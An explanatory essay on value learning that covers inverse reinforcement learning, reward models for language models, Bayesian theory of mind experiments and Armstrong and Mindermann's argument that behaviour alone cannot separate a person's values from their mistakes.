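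Their method describes a route ζ by its feature counts f_ζ, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and its reward is the weighted sum θ·f_ζ. The learner wants a probability for every route such that the average feature counts match those of the drivers it has observed. Many sets of probabilities would do that. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, so that the model has no preference between routes beyond what the feature counts require. These probabilities have the form

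P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes them add up to 1. The learner then looks for the weights θ that maximise the sum of log P(ζ | θ) over the observed routes, which means the weights that make those routes most probable. If the drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on motorway, and it keeps adjusting until the predicted and observed counts agree.

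Ziebart and colleagues tried this on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. Their model used 22 features for types of road and turn. On 7,403 trips not used to fit the model, its predicted route covered an average of 79% of the distance the driver took, compared with 72% for the fastest route. It predicted at least 90% of the driver's route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest route and about 51% for the model that applies the Boltzmann formula at each junction.

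This is good evidence that the method predicts routes, and weaker evidence that it recovers what drivers care about. The model used one set of weights for all 25 drivers. Also, if what drivers care about is a weighted sum of the features, a learner that matches their feature counts is guaranteed to do as well as they do, whatever their true weights are. This is an advantage when the goal is to copy taxi drivers, because the learned weights needn't be right. But Skalse and Abate point out that when researchers use IRL to understand someone's preferences, the inferred rewards have to be the person's own.

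The 2008 method suits road navigation, where each turn has a predictable result. A 2010 version, maximum causal entropy, works better when the results of actions depend on chance. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that most IRL had converged on maximum causal entropy by then.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

IRL researchers have known from the start that behaviour does not fully determine the rewards. If every state has a reward of zero, all actions are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. An all-zero reward therefore fits even somebody who works two jobs to put their children through school. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still lists the all-zero reward among those that explain any behaviour.

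Under the Boltzmann formula, three left turns are evidence against this answer, because zero rewards make left and right equally likely. The three turns then have a probability of 12.5%, compared with 39% if the reward for turning left is higher by 1. But Rawat and Rust describe another trivial answer that the formula can't exclude, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This fits any behaviour perfectly. It also treats every action as rewarding in itself, so the explanation for Miriam's vaccination would be that she enjoys being vaccinated.

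A less obvious ambiguity comes from what researchers call potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add a bonus to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Leaving a state cancels the bonus for entering it, so the bonus doesn't affect which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves this and shows that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other addition to the rewards is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

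Suppose Miriam turns right at a junction on her walk to work. Turning left would take her past a bakery, and the extra walking would have a reward of −1. A learner could add 10 to the reward for turning left and subtract 10 from the reward for walking on from the bakery. The left route would still total −1, so both reward functions predict that she turns right. If the council then reroutes the left-hand street so that it no longer passes the bakery, the original rewards still predict a right turn, but the altered ones predict a left turn, because the left route now totals 9 with the added 10 and without the subtracted 10.

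Rawat and Rust describe a simulation in which this mattered. Fu and colleagues trained controllers for a four-legged "ant" with two methods and then disabled two of its legs. One method had learned a reward that depended on how the ant's body worked during training, and its ant failed completely. The other method had learned the reward and the shaping bonus as separate functions and kept only the reward, and its ant learned a new way to crawl. The proof that this separation recovers the true reward assumes that each action has a deterministic outcome and that rewards depend only on the state.

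Extra information can reduce the ambiguity. Watching Miriam after the street changed would distinguish the two reward functions. In general, according to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its rewards up to a constant. Economists often assume they know the reward for one option. In a study of serial fiction, for example, Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who stops reading gets a reward of zero, and measured the appeal of the next episode relative to that. If such an assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, even if the model fits the behaviour perfectly. The two-environment proof also depends on the behavioural model being right.

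### An explanation whose form is fixed

People who work on IRL often describe it as explaining behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the task as finding the parameters that best explain what the expert did. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) contrasts IRL, which explains behaviour through rewards, with models that directly score a robot's progress on its task. The description fits fairly well, because an IRL algorithm compares many hypotheses about what a person wants, selects those that make the person's choices most probable or most clearly right, and has rules for breaking ties. Ng and Russell's penalty also resembles the explanatory virtue of simplicity.

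But all of these hypotheses have the same form: the person did it because it brought them more reward, give or take some error. The researcher fixes that form in advance, and the learner only fills in the numbers. While a detective can conclude that the butler did it, that the victim fell, or that there was no crime, a standard IRL learner that watches Ben pick up the wrong can of fish can only infer how much he likes each kind, unless someone has built the possibility of misreading labels into the behavioural model.

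Defenders of IRL can reply that any learner must assume something about how values lead to choices, and that it is better to state the assumption in an equation that others can criticise. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader suggested that a machine could first learn how people want their lives to go, and then work out their values from those lives. The reply was that this also contains a model of human error, in which anything people do may be mistaken except what they say about how they want to live. That assumption could also be wrong. Sceptics go further and ask what could justify one division of behaviour into rewards and mistakes over another.

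Researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions in this approach. Wei and colleagues estimate both a person's rewards and their beliefs about how the world works, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* drops the assumption that a person's policy stays the same over time. Each change allows explanations that earlier methods excluded, but a researcher still had to think of those explanations first.

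### Maps, fraud and language models

The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters estimated route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the maximum-entropy objective to find the rewards that make fraudsters' recorded actions most probable.

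The same model of choice is also common in the training of language models. Developers show people two answers to a prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, to predict these judgements, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual assumption is that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

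Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and it is the Boltzmann formula with two options and α = 1. If answer A scores 1 more than answer B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time, as in the fork example. The method also has the same weaknesses as in that example. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predictions. And if raters tend to pick the longer answer without reading either, the reward model scores longer answers higher, as if raters valued length.

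*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) finds that comparisons have become the most widely used kind of subjective feedback, largely because they are practical to collect in bulk. It also describes newer work that learns rewards from examples of good answers, which is closer to classical IRL. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) tests this approach, starting from a small language model that had already learned to imitate a set of example conversations. Such a model's own log-probabilities can serve as a reward, but this is the trivial answer that fits any behaviour. On RewardBench, a standard test made of pairs of answers, a reward model trained by IRL with the help of artificial comparisons gave the preferred answer the higher score more often than the log-probabilities did. The examples therefore supported a better guide to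 people's preferences than a record of which answers were common. However, RewardBench measures agreement with recorded judgements, so a reward model could also do well by reproducing the raters' mistakes.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learn a reward for a language model from a small set of features of each response, using a simple classifier that tells the example answers apart from the model's own. They improved the model's answers both by using the reward to choose among finished responses and by using it for further training. Because the reward has so few parts, people can inspect what it favours. But somebody has to draw up the list of features, as with the taxi drivers' 22, and a quality that nobody listed can't get a weight of its own.

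## The Bayesian theory of mind view: infer beliefs and desires together

If Ben frowns when he opens his can of anchovies, he probably thought he was buying tuna. Bayesian theory of mind lets a machine draw that conclusion because it treats both what a person believes and what they want as unknown.

"Theory of mind" is the human capacity to reason about other agents' mental states, such as beliefs and desires. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, presented a computational framework for it. The case for giving machines this capacity is that people are good at it from an early age. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, point out that even 18-month-olds offer to help an adult whose plan has failed, which requires them to infer the adult's goal from an action that didn't achieve it. *Towards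 Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), which combines the approach with a language model, describes the proposal that human cooperation and trust depend on people noticing what others don't know. If people can make these inferences after watching someone for a few seconds, researchers can try to model how they do it and check the model's answers against people's.

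### Running a planner backwards

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares inferring beliefs and desires from actions to vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and a viewer has to work back from the image to the scene. Similarly, planning turns a person's beliefs and desires into actions, and an observer has to work back from the actions to what the person believes and wants.

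The best-known example comes from Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. A hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, stops, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he likes Lebanese food least and Mexican food best, even though the Mexican truck isn't there, and that he had expected to find it round the corner.

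To reach this conclusion, the model needs a prior over combinations of beliefs and desires. It represents his desires as a number for each truck, and subtracts a small amount for every step he takes. It represents his beliefs as probabilities for what is in the far spot. Baker and colleagues spread the prior roughly evenly over the possibilities.

The model also needs a planner. It assumes that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and then chooses according to the Boltzmann formula. Bayes' rule runs all this in reverse. For a single action, with V for what he sees,

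P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

From right to left, the terms are the prior over his initial beliefs B₀, his desires D and the situation S; the probability that he sees V in that situation; the probability that seeing it changes his beliefs to B₁; and the probability that he then takes action A.

A simplified version is easy to work out by hand. Suppose the student ranks the three trucks in one of six orders and expects either the Mexican or the Lebanese truck in the far spot. That gives twelve combinations of ranking and belief, each with a starting probability of about 8%. He walks round the building with a probability of 90% if he ranks the truck he expects to find there above the Korean one, and 10% otherwise. Once he has seen the Lebanese truck, he turns back with a probability of 90% if he prefers Korean food to Lebanese, and 10% otherwise.

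When he walks past the Korean truck, six of the candidates rise to 15% each and the others fall below 2%. When he turns back, one of those six rises to 47%, and none of the other eleven candidates is above about 5%. In the leading candidate, he ranks the trucks Mexican, Korean, Lebanese, and he expected to find the Mexican one.

An IRL learner that assumes the student knows where the trucks are would learn nothing from the same walk about which food he prefers. If he prefers Lebanese food to Korean, he had a 90% chance of going round the building and a 10% chance of turning back. If he prefers Korean, those chances were 10% and 90%. The whole walk therefore has a 9% probability under either preference, and the learner has to treat half of it as a mistake. Baker and colleagues treat models of this kind as special cases of their own model in which the person's beliefs are always true.

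The example also shows how this view differs from inference to the best explanation. Under the textbook rule for that method, a machine would accept the candidate with a probability of 47% and discard the rest, even though that candidate is more likely than not to be wrong about something. A Bayesian learner keeps all twelve candidates. If it had to buy the student's lunch from one of the two trucks on campus, it could add up the probabilities of the candidates in which he prefers Korean food to Lebanese, which total 73%. It could also decide that 73% isn't enough and ask him.

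### Aliens in a maze

The 2009 experiments left beliefs out and tested only whether people infer goals in this way. Sixteen participants watched animations of dots, described as intelligent aliens, moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. They paid attention to routes the alien could have taken but didn't. For example, if an alien went round a wall that had a gap, they thought it less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached faster through the gap.

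The model's performance depends on which goals its prior allows. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman walking down a street who stops, turns, and runs back the way she came. She may be taking an erratic route to a single goal, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter. They built a version of the model for each possibility and compared all three with the rule of thumb that an agent wants whatever it last moved towards.

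In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the route and then judged which goal the alien had in mind earlier. In a third, 23 people saw up to four journeys by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The numbers below are correlations with people's average answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Model | Goal partway along | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Next route |
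|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because the rule of thumb scored 0.96 on the same task. Most aliens were walking fairly directly to one place, and any sensible method gets those right. The third experiment is better evidence. When an alien kept passing through the same out-of-the-way square, people predicted that it would go there again, and only the model that allowed for stops made the same prediction. But that model did badly at judging earlier goals in hindsight, so no single prior matched people's judgments throughout. Someone building a value learner this way would have to work out which kinds of goal to allow in each situation.

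An explanation with more stops can always fit a route more closely. In the extreme case, the explanation would be that the alien wanted to visit every square it crossed. The model avoids this because it gives goals with a stop a lower prior probability than goals without one, so it infers a stop only when the detour is long or the alien repeats it. Similarly, a man who strays a few streets from his usual way home once may just have been wandering, but if he does it every Thursday, he is probably buying groceries.

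### What people made of the food trucks

In the first food-truck experiment, 16 people watched the student in 73 scenarios. They rated how much he liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far spot when he set out. The full model's estimates correlated with these ratings at 0.91 for his desires and 0.78 for his beliefs.

Baker and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. A version in which the student always knew where the trucks were couldn't predict the belief ratings at all, and its correlation with the desire ratings fell to 0.72. The drop for desires matters more for learning values, because it means that a learner with the wrong idea of what people know will also disagree with human observers about what those people want. A version in which walking took no effort had correlations of 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs. A formula that used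 only the direction of movement did as well as the full model on beliefs, with a correlation of 0.77, though Baker and colleagues had fitted its ten weights to the participants' answers. Its correlation for desires was only 0.62.

The second experiment hid the food from its 176 participants. They knew which of three carts the student liked best and which least, and that either of his two favourites might be closed. They had to infer each cart's location from his route alone. If he looked north, went west, and then came back to eat at the north cart, nearly everyone agreed that his second choice was in the north and that his favourite, in the west, was closed. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.46 to 0.63 for the three simpler models. Baker and colleagues had not designed the model for this task, which makes the result more convincing than another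 good fit on the original task would be.

Some of the researchers' choices helped the model. They set its reliability parameter to the value that best matched the participants, though they checked the fit on scenarios they had not used to set it. They also left five scenarios out of the first experiment because the student's path made no sense for a rational agent, but a machine learning from real people can't exclude such behavior.

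### Effort as evidence of value

Both sets of experiments assume that people weigh what they want against the effort of getting it. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that humans assume this about one another from infancy. On their account, an observer expects people to choose whatever has the highest utility U, which is the reward R of reaching a goal minus the cost C of the actions it takes:

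U = R − C

In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose between crackers and cookies. It took the crackers when both were equally far away and the cookies when the cookies were closer. The children said that it preferred crackers, since it took the cookies only when they were easier to get. Counting its choices alone would suggest that it liked both equally.

Infants seem to make a similar inference before they can talk. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed 80 ten-month-olds an animated character that sometimes crossed an obstacle to reach one of two other characters. It would jump a low barrier but not a medium one to reach the first, and a medium barrier but not a tall one to reach the second. It reached and refused each equally often, so only the effort differed. The barriers then disappeared,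 and the character went to one or the other.

Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. They looked for an average of 27.0 seconds when the character chose the goal it had made less effort to reach, and 21.6 seconds when it chose the other. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ramps and with gaps in the ground, to check that the infants weren't just responding to height or distance, and got the same result each time. Looking time is an indirect measure, but the researchers had fixed their sample sizes and analyses in advance.

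Other infant studies have mixed results on how far this ability extends. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked longer when a character took the harder of two ways to the same goal. But *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* found no sign that 12-month-olds expected a helper to choose the action that would save the other character the most effort.

A value learner could use the same principle, but different combinations of costs and rewards can explain the same behaviour. Somebody who walks an hour to a café may love its coffee or love walking. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people start by assuming that the action is the cost and the outcome is the reward, and look for another explanation only if that one fails. A value learner that did the same would treat the walk as a cost even for someone who enjoys walking, and so overestimate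 how much that person likes the coffee.

### Building mistakes into the planner

The only mistakes considered so far are false beliefs and random slips, but people also go wrong in predictable ways. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day, wishes they could quit, and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats the smoking as a free choice plus some random noise could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

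Evans and colleagues handle such cases by building the weakness into the planner as hyperbolic discounting. The value of a reward after delay d is proportional to 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

In Evans and colleagues' main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. Suppose doughnuts are worth 6 to her and the café 10, she starts three minutes from the shop and five from the café, and k is 1 per minute. At the start, the doughnuts have a discounted value of 6/4 = 1.5 and the café 10/6 = 1.67, so she heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnuts are worth their full 6, while the café, still two minutes away, has a discounted value of 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call an agent like Alice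 naive because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Beth has similar tastes but foresees that she would change her mind at the shop, so she takes a longer route that avoids it.

A learner with this planner treats the impatience, the foresight and the beliefs as unknowns and infers them along with the preferences. It often finds several plausible explanations. For example, Beth's long route also passes a noodle shop that is closed. If she thought the shop was open, her route is evidence that she likes noodles, but if she knew it was closed, the route isn't evidence either way. The learner therefore has to infer what she wants and what she believes together.

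Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same routes. One group of 120 participants knew that the person had accurate beliefs and had seen them choose the café before. These participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Other participants, who lacked this background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked those explanations above temptation. With the numbers above, temptation explains Alice's route only if the café is worth between 9 and 18 to her. If it were worth less, she would not have set out for it, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the doughnuts. An explanation that works only for such a narrow range of values makes the behaviour less probable overall.

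In the last experiment, the person chose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking a longer route to reach the café. The model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, whereas a model that left out temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts. Of 50 participants, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with their model. The result is equally consistent with an even split, but even then about half the participants did not assume that the person most liked what they chose most often.

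Planning is another source of mistakes, since nobody can think through every consequence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model an agent that considers a limited number of future situations, carries out the most promising partial plan it finds, and then plans again from where it ends up. The number of situations it considers varies at random and is seldom very small or very large. The observer keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, and drops those that stop matching what the agent does. The observer extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, so it doesn't need to work out the best route to every goal in advance.

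One of their test games is a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems. In one run, a player who wants the blue gem uses a key on the first door in the way and then gets stuck, because it should have collected two other keys first. The observer still infers that the player wanted the blue gem. Eight people judged ten such runs, and the model's correlation with their average judgements was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Bayesian IRL method that treats errors as Boltzmann noise. When the player turned back for a forgotten key, the IRL method kept favouring the wrong gem, because the Boltzmann formula makes it fairly likely that a player will undo its own moves for no reason.

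Researchers have continued this work. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the observer infers an agent's goal and its beliefs at each step, and the agent chooses actions that seem to take little effort given what it believes about its situation. The observer can then explain a change of direction as the agent learning something while keeping the same goal. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends inverse planning from people walking alone to interactions between people.

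### Agreeing with people and being right

These experiments mostly measure agreement with human observers, who may be wrong. The student in the food-truck experiments was a triangle on a screen and had no desires, so the participants' answers could be neither right nor wrong. The correlation of 0.91 shows only that the model's inferences about desires resemble people's.

The researchers largely accept this. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say the naive utility calculus describes people's intuitive theory of how others act and isn't a scientific theory of behavior. They compare it to intuitive physics, which is oversimplified but good enough for catching a ball. Baker and colleagues think people may really plan efficiently when walking towards food, so observers who assume this will usually be right. In other areas, they suggest, observers may credit people with more rationality than they have,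 which would explain why psychologists' demonstrations of irrational choice are so surprising.

A better test is to compare the inferences with goals that the experimenters already know. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did this, mostly with simulated players. Three quarters of the way through the gem game, their method's top guess was correct 74% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. But many of the simulated players planned exactly as the method assumed, which made the task easier. The results from five human players are more informative, because nobody had programmed how they planned. The method identified their goals 79% of the time in the gem game and 73% of the time in a game where players stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words.

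This is evidence that the approach can find true goals as well as plausible ones. But it comes from very few people, and from games with a short list of possible goals, one of which was certain to be correct. No such list exists for the smoker's values, and the smoker's friends may disagree about them. Evans and colleagues used human judgements as their standard because they assumed that people are good at reading one another in simple, familiar situations, and they call for other standards for harder ones. A sceptic could accept all these results and still argue that observers agree with one another because they share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that the model agrees with them because researchers gave it the same assumptions.

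## The sceptical view: behaviour cannot settle what a person values

The sceptics' doubts would remain even if data were unlimited. In 2015, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine's task is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano called this "the easy goal inference problem" and thought it was still wide open.

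The table already predicts the person perfectly, so the machine can't improve by making better predictions. To do better than the person, it has to identify which entries are mistakes. Machine learning usually judges models by their accuracy, which doesn't separate mistakes from the rest of the person's behaviour. That is why Christiano called the model of people's errors "the main affair". He accepted that simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but thought they were not good enough for designing a city or running a company.

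Armstrong and Mindermann formalised this worry. They also assume that the learner knows the person's complete policy π, and ask which pairs of a planner p and a reward function R would produce it, meaning that p(R) = π.

### Five explanations of the same meals

Suppose someone eats salad at home and cake at parties, and is never in any other situation. Most observers would say this person wants to be healthy but is weak-willed at parties. That explanation fits, but so do the other four in this table, which apply Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions to the example. Each pair of numbers gives the reward for salad and then for cake.

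| Explanation | Rewards at home | Rewards at parties | How the planner chooses | What a helpful machine would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants health, weak-willed at parties | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | At home, the higher reward; at parties, always cake | Salad in both places |
| Wants nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Always salad at home and cake at parties | Anything |
| Wants to do exactly what they do | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | The higher reward | Salad at home, cake at parties |
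| Wants not to do what they do | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | The lower reward | Cake at home, salad at parties |
| Wants cake, and defeats themselves at home | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | At home, the lower reward; at parties, always cake | Cake in both places |

All five predict the same meals, yet they recommend every possible menu between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three explanations in the middle of the table degenerate. "Wants nothing" has an indifferent planner, which ignores the rewards and follows the policy. "Wants to do exactly what they do" has a greedy planner, which takes whatever brings the most immediate reward, and a reward function that pays 1 for following the policy. "Wants not to do what they do" reverses both the greedy planner and its rewards, and the two reversals cancel out. The bottom row reverses the sensible explanation in the same way. If −p is the planner that treats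 any reward function as p would treat its negative, then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that every reward function fits every policy, given some planner. They prove this in one line by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the policy.

Suppose a learner considers only two candidates, "wants health" and "wants cake". The person can eat either salad or cake at home, and either one at parties, so there are four possible policies. A planner assigns one of the four to each candidate, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 planners. Four of them assign salad at home and cake at parties to "wants health", and four assign the same policy to "wants cake". If the learner starts out thinking all 16 planners are equally likely, observing these meals doesn't change the odds between health and cake. It can learn something from them only if it already considers some planners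 more likely than others.

The machine also cannot guarantee low regret by acting cautiously. Regret is how far a result falls short of the best possible one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues which shows that, whatever the machine does, some reward function gives it at least half the greatest possible regret. At a single meal, the worst mistake is to serve something worth −1 when the alternative is worth +1, which is a regret of 2. A machine that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 in that case, and no other method guarantees less.

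Other researchers accept this part of the argument. In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, Rohin Shah agreed that, without further assumptions, nobody can distinguish a person who pursues a goal perfectly from one who has the opposite goal and always does the worst thing for it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still takes Armstrong and Mindermann's result as its starting point.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

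Many theorems show that learning is impossible without assumptions, and the usual remedy is to prefer simpler hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference does not rule out a planner that ignores its rewards, even though such a planner looks contrived.

They measure complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. This is called Kolmogorov complexity, written K. A program for any pair that fits becomes a program for the policy if a programmer adds an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. A program for the policy becomes a program for a degenerate pair with another short addition, such as "follow this policy and ignore the rewards". Together, these give

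K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c

where c is the length of the additions. A degenerate pair is therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits, whatever that turns out to be. Reversing the sensible pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as complex as the sensible one.

These proofs depend on c being small, and c depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann rule out such languages by definition and argue informally that ordinary languages can express all the additions briefly.

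The size of c matters because the standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of program. If c were 20 bits, a degenerate pair could be about a million times less probable than the simplest pair. A reviewer of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper made a similar point and asked for upper limits on the constant. This objection applies less to the reversed pair. "Take the highest" is no shorter than "take the lowest", and "+1 for salad" is no shorter than "−1 for salad", so there is no obvious reason for the sensible version to be more probable.

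Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help either. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other degenerate pairs also survive if planners can read the program that computes the rewards. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours "wants nothing", the simplest possible reward function, and limiting only the complexity of the planner favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs in their pure form, but a learner could combine them and conclude that the person eats salad at home regardless of what they want and eats cake at parties because they want to do whatever they do there.

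### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

These results leave open how complex the sensible pair is. If it were the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, a preference for simplicity would favour it over the degenerate pairs, though perhaps only slightly. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is considerably more complex than the degenerate pairs, but they call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. A formal argument would be difficult because it would need a formal definition of "sensible", which would already solve most of the problem.

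One argument is that human bias is intricate. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of a person has to specify how strong each such bias is in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the line between bias and preference depends on who draws it. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account that draws the line in one place therefore contains information that the behaviour doesn't. People have also studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule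 for separating goals from mistakes.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that these arguments show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the person's behaviour. Human behaviour is complex too. If the salad eater has eaten a thousand meals, each in a different setting, the shortest way to generate all of them might be "wants health, but gives in when other people are eating cake". A degenerate pair has to contain the whole policy, so its shortest version would then be something like "ignore the rewards and do what a health-seeker who gives in to company would do", which is the sensible explanation with more added. A learner that tried shorter explanations first would reach the sensible one before the degenerate one.

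Kokotajlo also argued that the same reasoning would prevent physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions. If laws L applied to conditions C produce everything that happens, E, then L(C) = E, which has the same form as p(R) = π. Two degenerate pairs would also satisfy this equation: an empty universe with the law "E happens", and a universe that starts with all of E written into it and has laws that do nothing. We could not use either pair to work out what would have happened if things had been different. Under the law "E happens", for example, publishing nuclear launch codes would have made no difference. Few philosophers of science would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics.

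Armstrong answered that physicists mainly want to predict what happens, which corresponds to finding a person's policy. A perfect physicist with all the data would have nothing left to do, but someone who knew a person's complete policy would still have to divide it into goals and mistakes. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and they need to know the laws on their own to work that out.

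Another commenter found a difference that seems more important. Physicists see the same laws act on many different states, because the state changes from moment to moment. An observer sees a person's planner act on only one reward function, the one that person has. To see the planner at work as physicists see the laws, the observer would have to watch the salad eater choose meals while holding different values.

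Armstrong and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much information the sensible pair contains. Armstrong compared the pairs to compressed files. A degenerate pair unpacks into the person's behaviour and almost nothing else, because it implies that the person never makes a mistake or always does. The sensible pair unpacks into the behaviour and a record of which choices were mistakes, so it should be a bigger file. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the conclusion, because if the sensible pair is the shortest program for the behaviour, the record of mistakes adds no length. Armstrong granted that this was possible, but argued against it on the grounds that nobody has found a simple way to derive people's biases from their behaviour. This is fairly weak evidence, since nobody has found the shortest program for human behaviour either.

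Kokotajlo's objection leaves the conjecture unproved, but the problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on it. Armstrong pointed out that we can't use simplicity to tell any pair from its negative. Kokotajlo thought that this proved too much as well, since a double negative can be added to a theory in any field and simplicity still works there. But in most fields the doubly negated theory makes the same predictions and leads to the same advice, so it doesn't matter which version we use. Reversing a person's values does change the advice, so a machine that served the salad eater's reversed values would bring cake.

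Kokotajlo suspected that simplicity would not be enough, although he noted that people seem to rely on it when they decide that a showy donor cares more about looking generous than about the poor. He expected the best theory of a person to have many parts, which might not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to argue about which parts a machine should serve and which it should try to improve on.

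### Adding normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose solving this by giving the learner normative assumptions, such as those they think people already share. They compare their result to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

In the salad example, if we assume that nobody picks an option because it is the worst for them, we can rule out the two explanations in which the person seeks the lower reward. If we also assume that everybody wants something, we can rule out the explanation with no rewards. The remaining explanations are that the person seeks health or that they want to do exactly what they do.

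But it also leaves an explanation that isn't in the table. The person may love cake and eat salad at home out of habit. This explanation is as ordinary as the first but attributes the opposite values to the person, and neither assumption excludes it. If the person came home from parties wishing they had left the cake alone, we could choose between the two explanations by also assuming that people's regrets are accurate. Without that third assumption, the regret is only more behaviour to explain, since a cake lover might express it to please a doctor.

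The same applies to anything people say or write about themselves. A commenter in the exchange with Kokotajlo suggested that the right explanation also has to fit remarks such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now". Armstrong (2020) argues in *Learning human preferences* that the theorem would still hold even if a learner had all of human writing, because the learner could explain every sentence as something a perfectly rational person wanted to say. People know when not to take a politician literally because they already have some idea of what politicians want.

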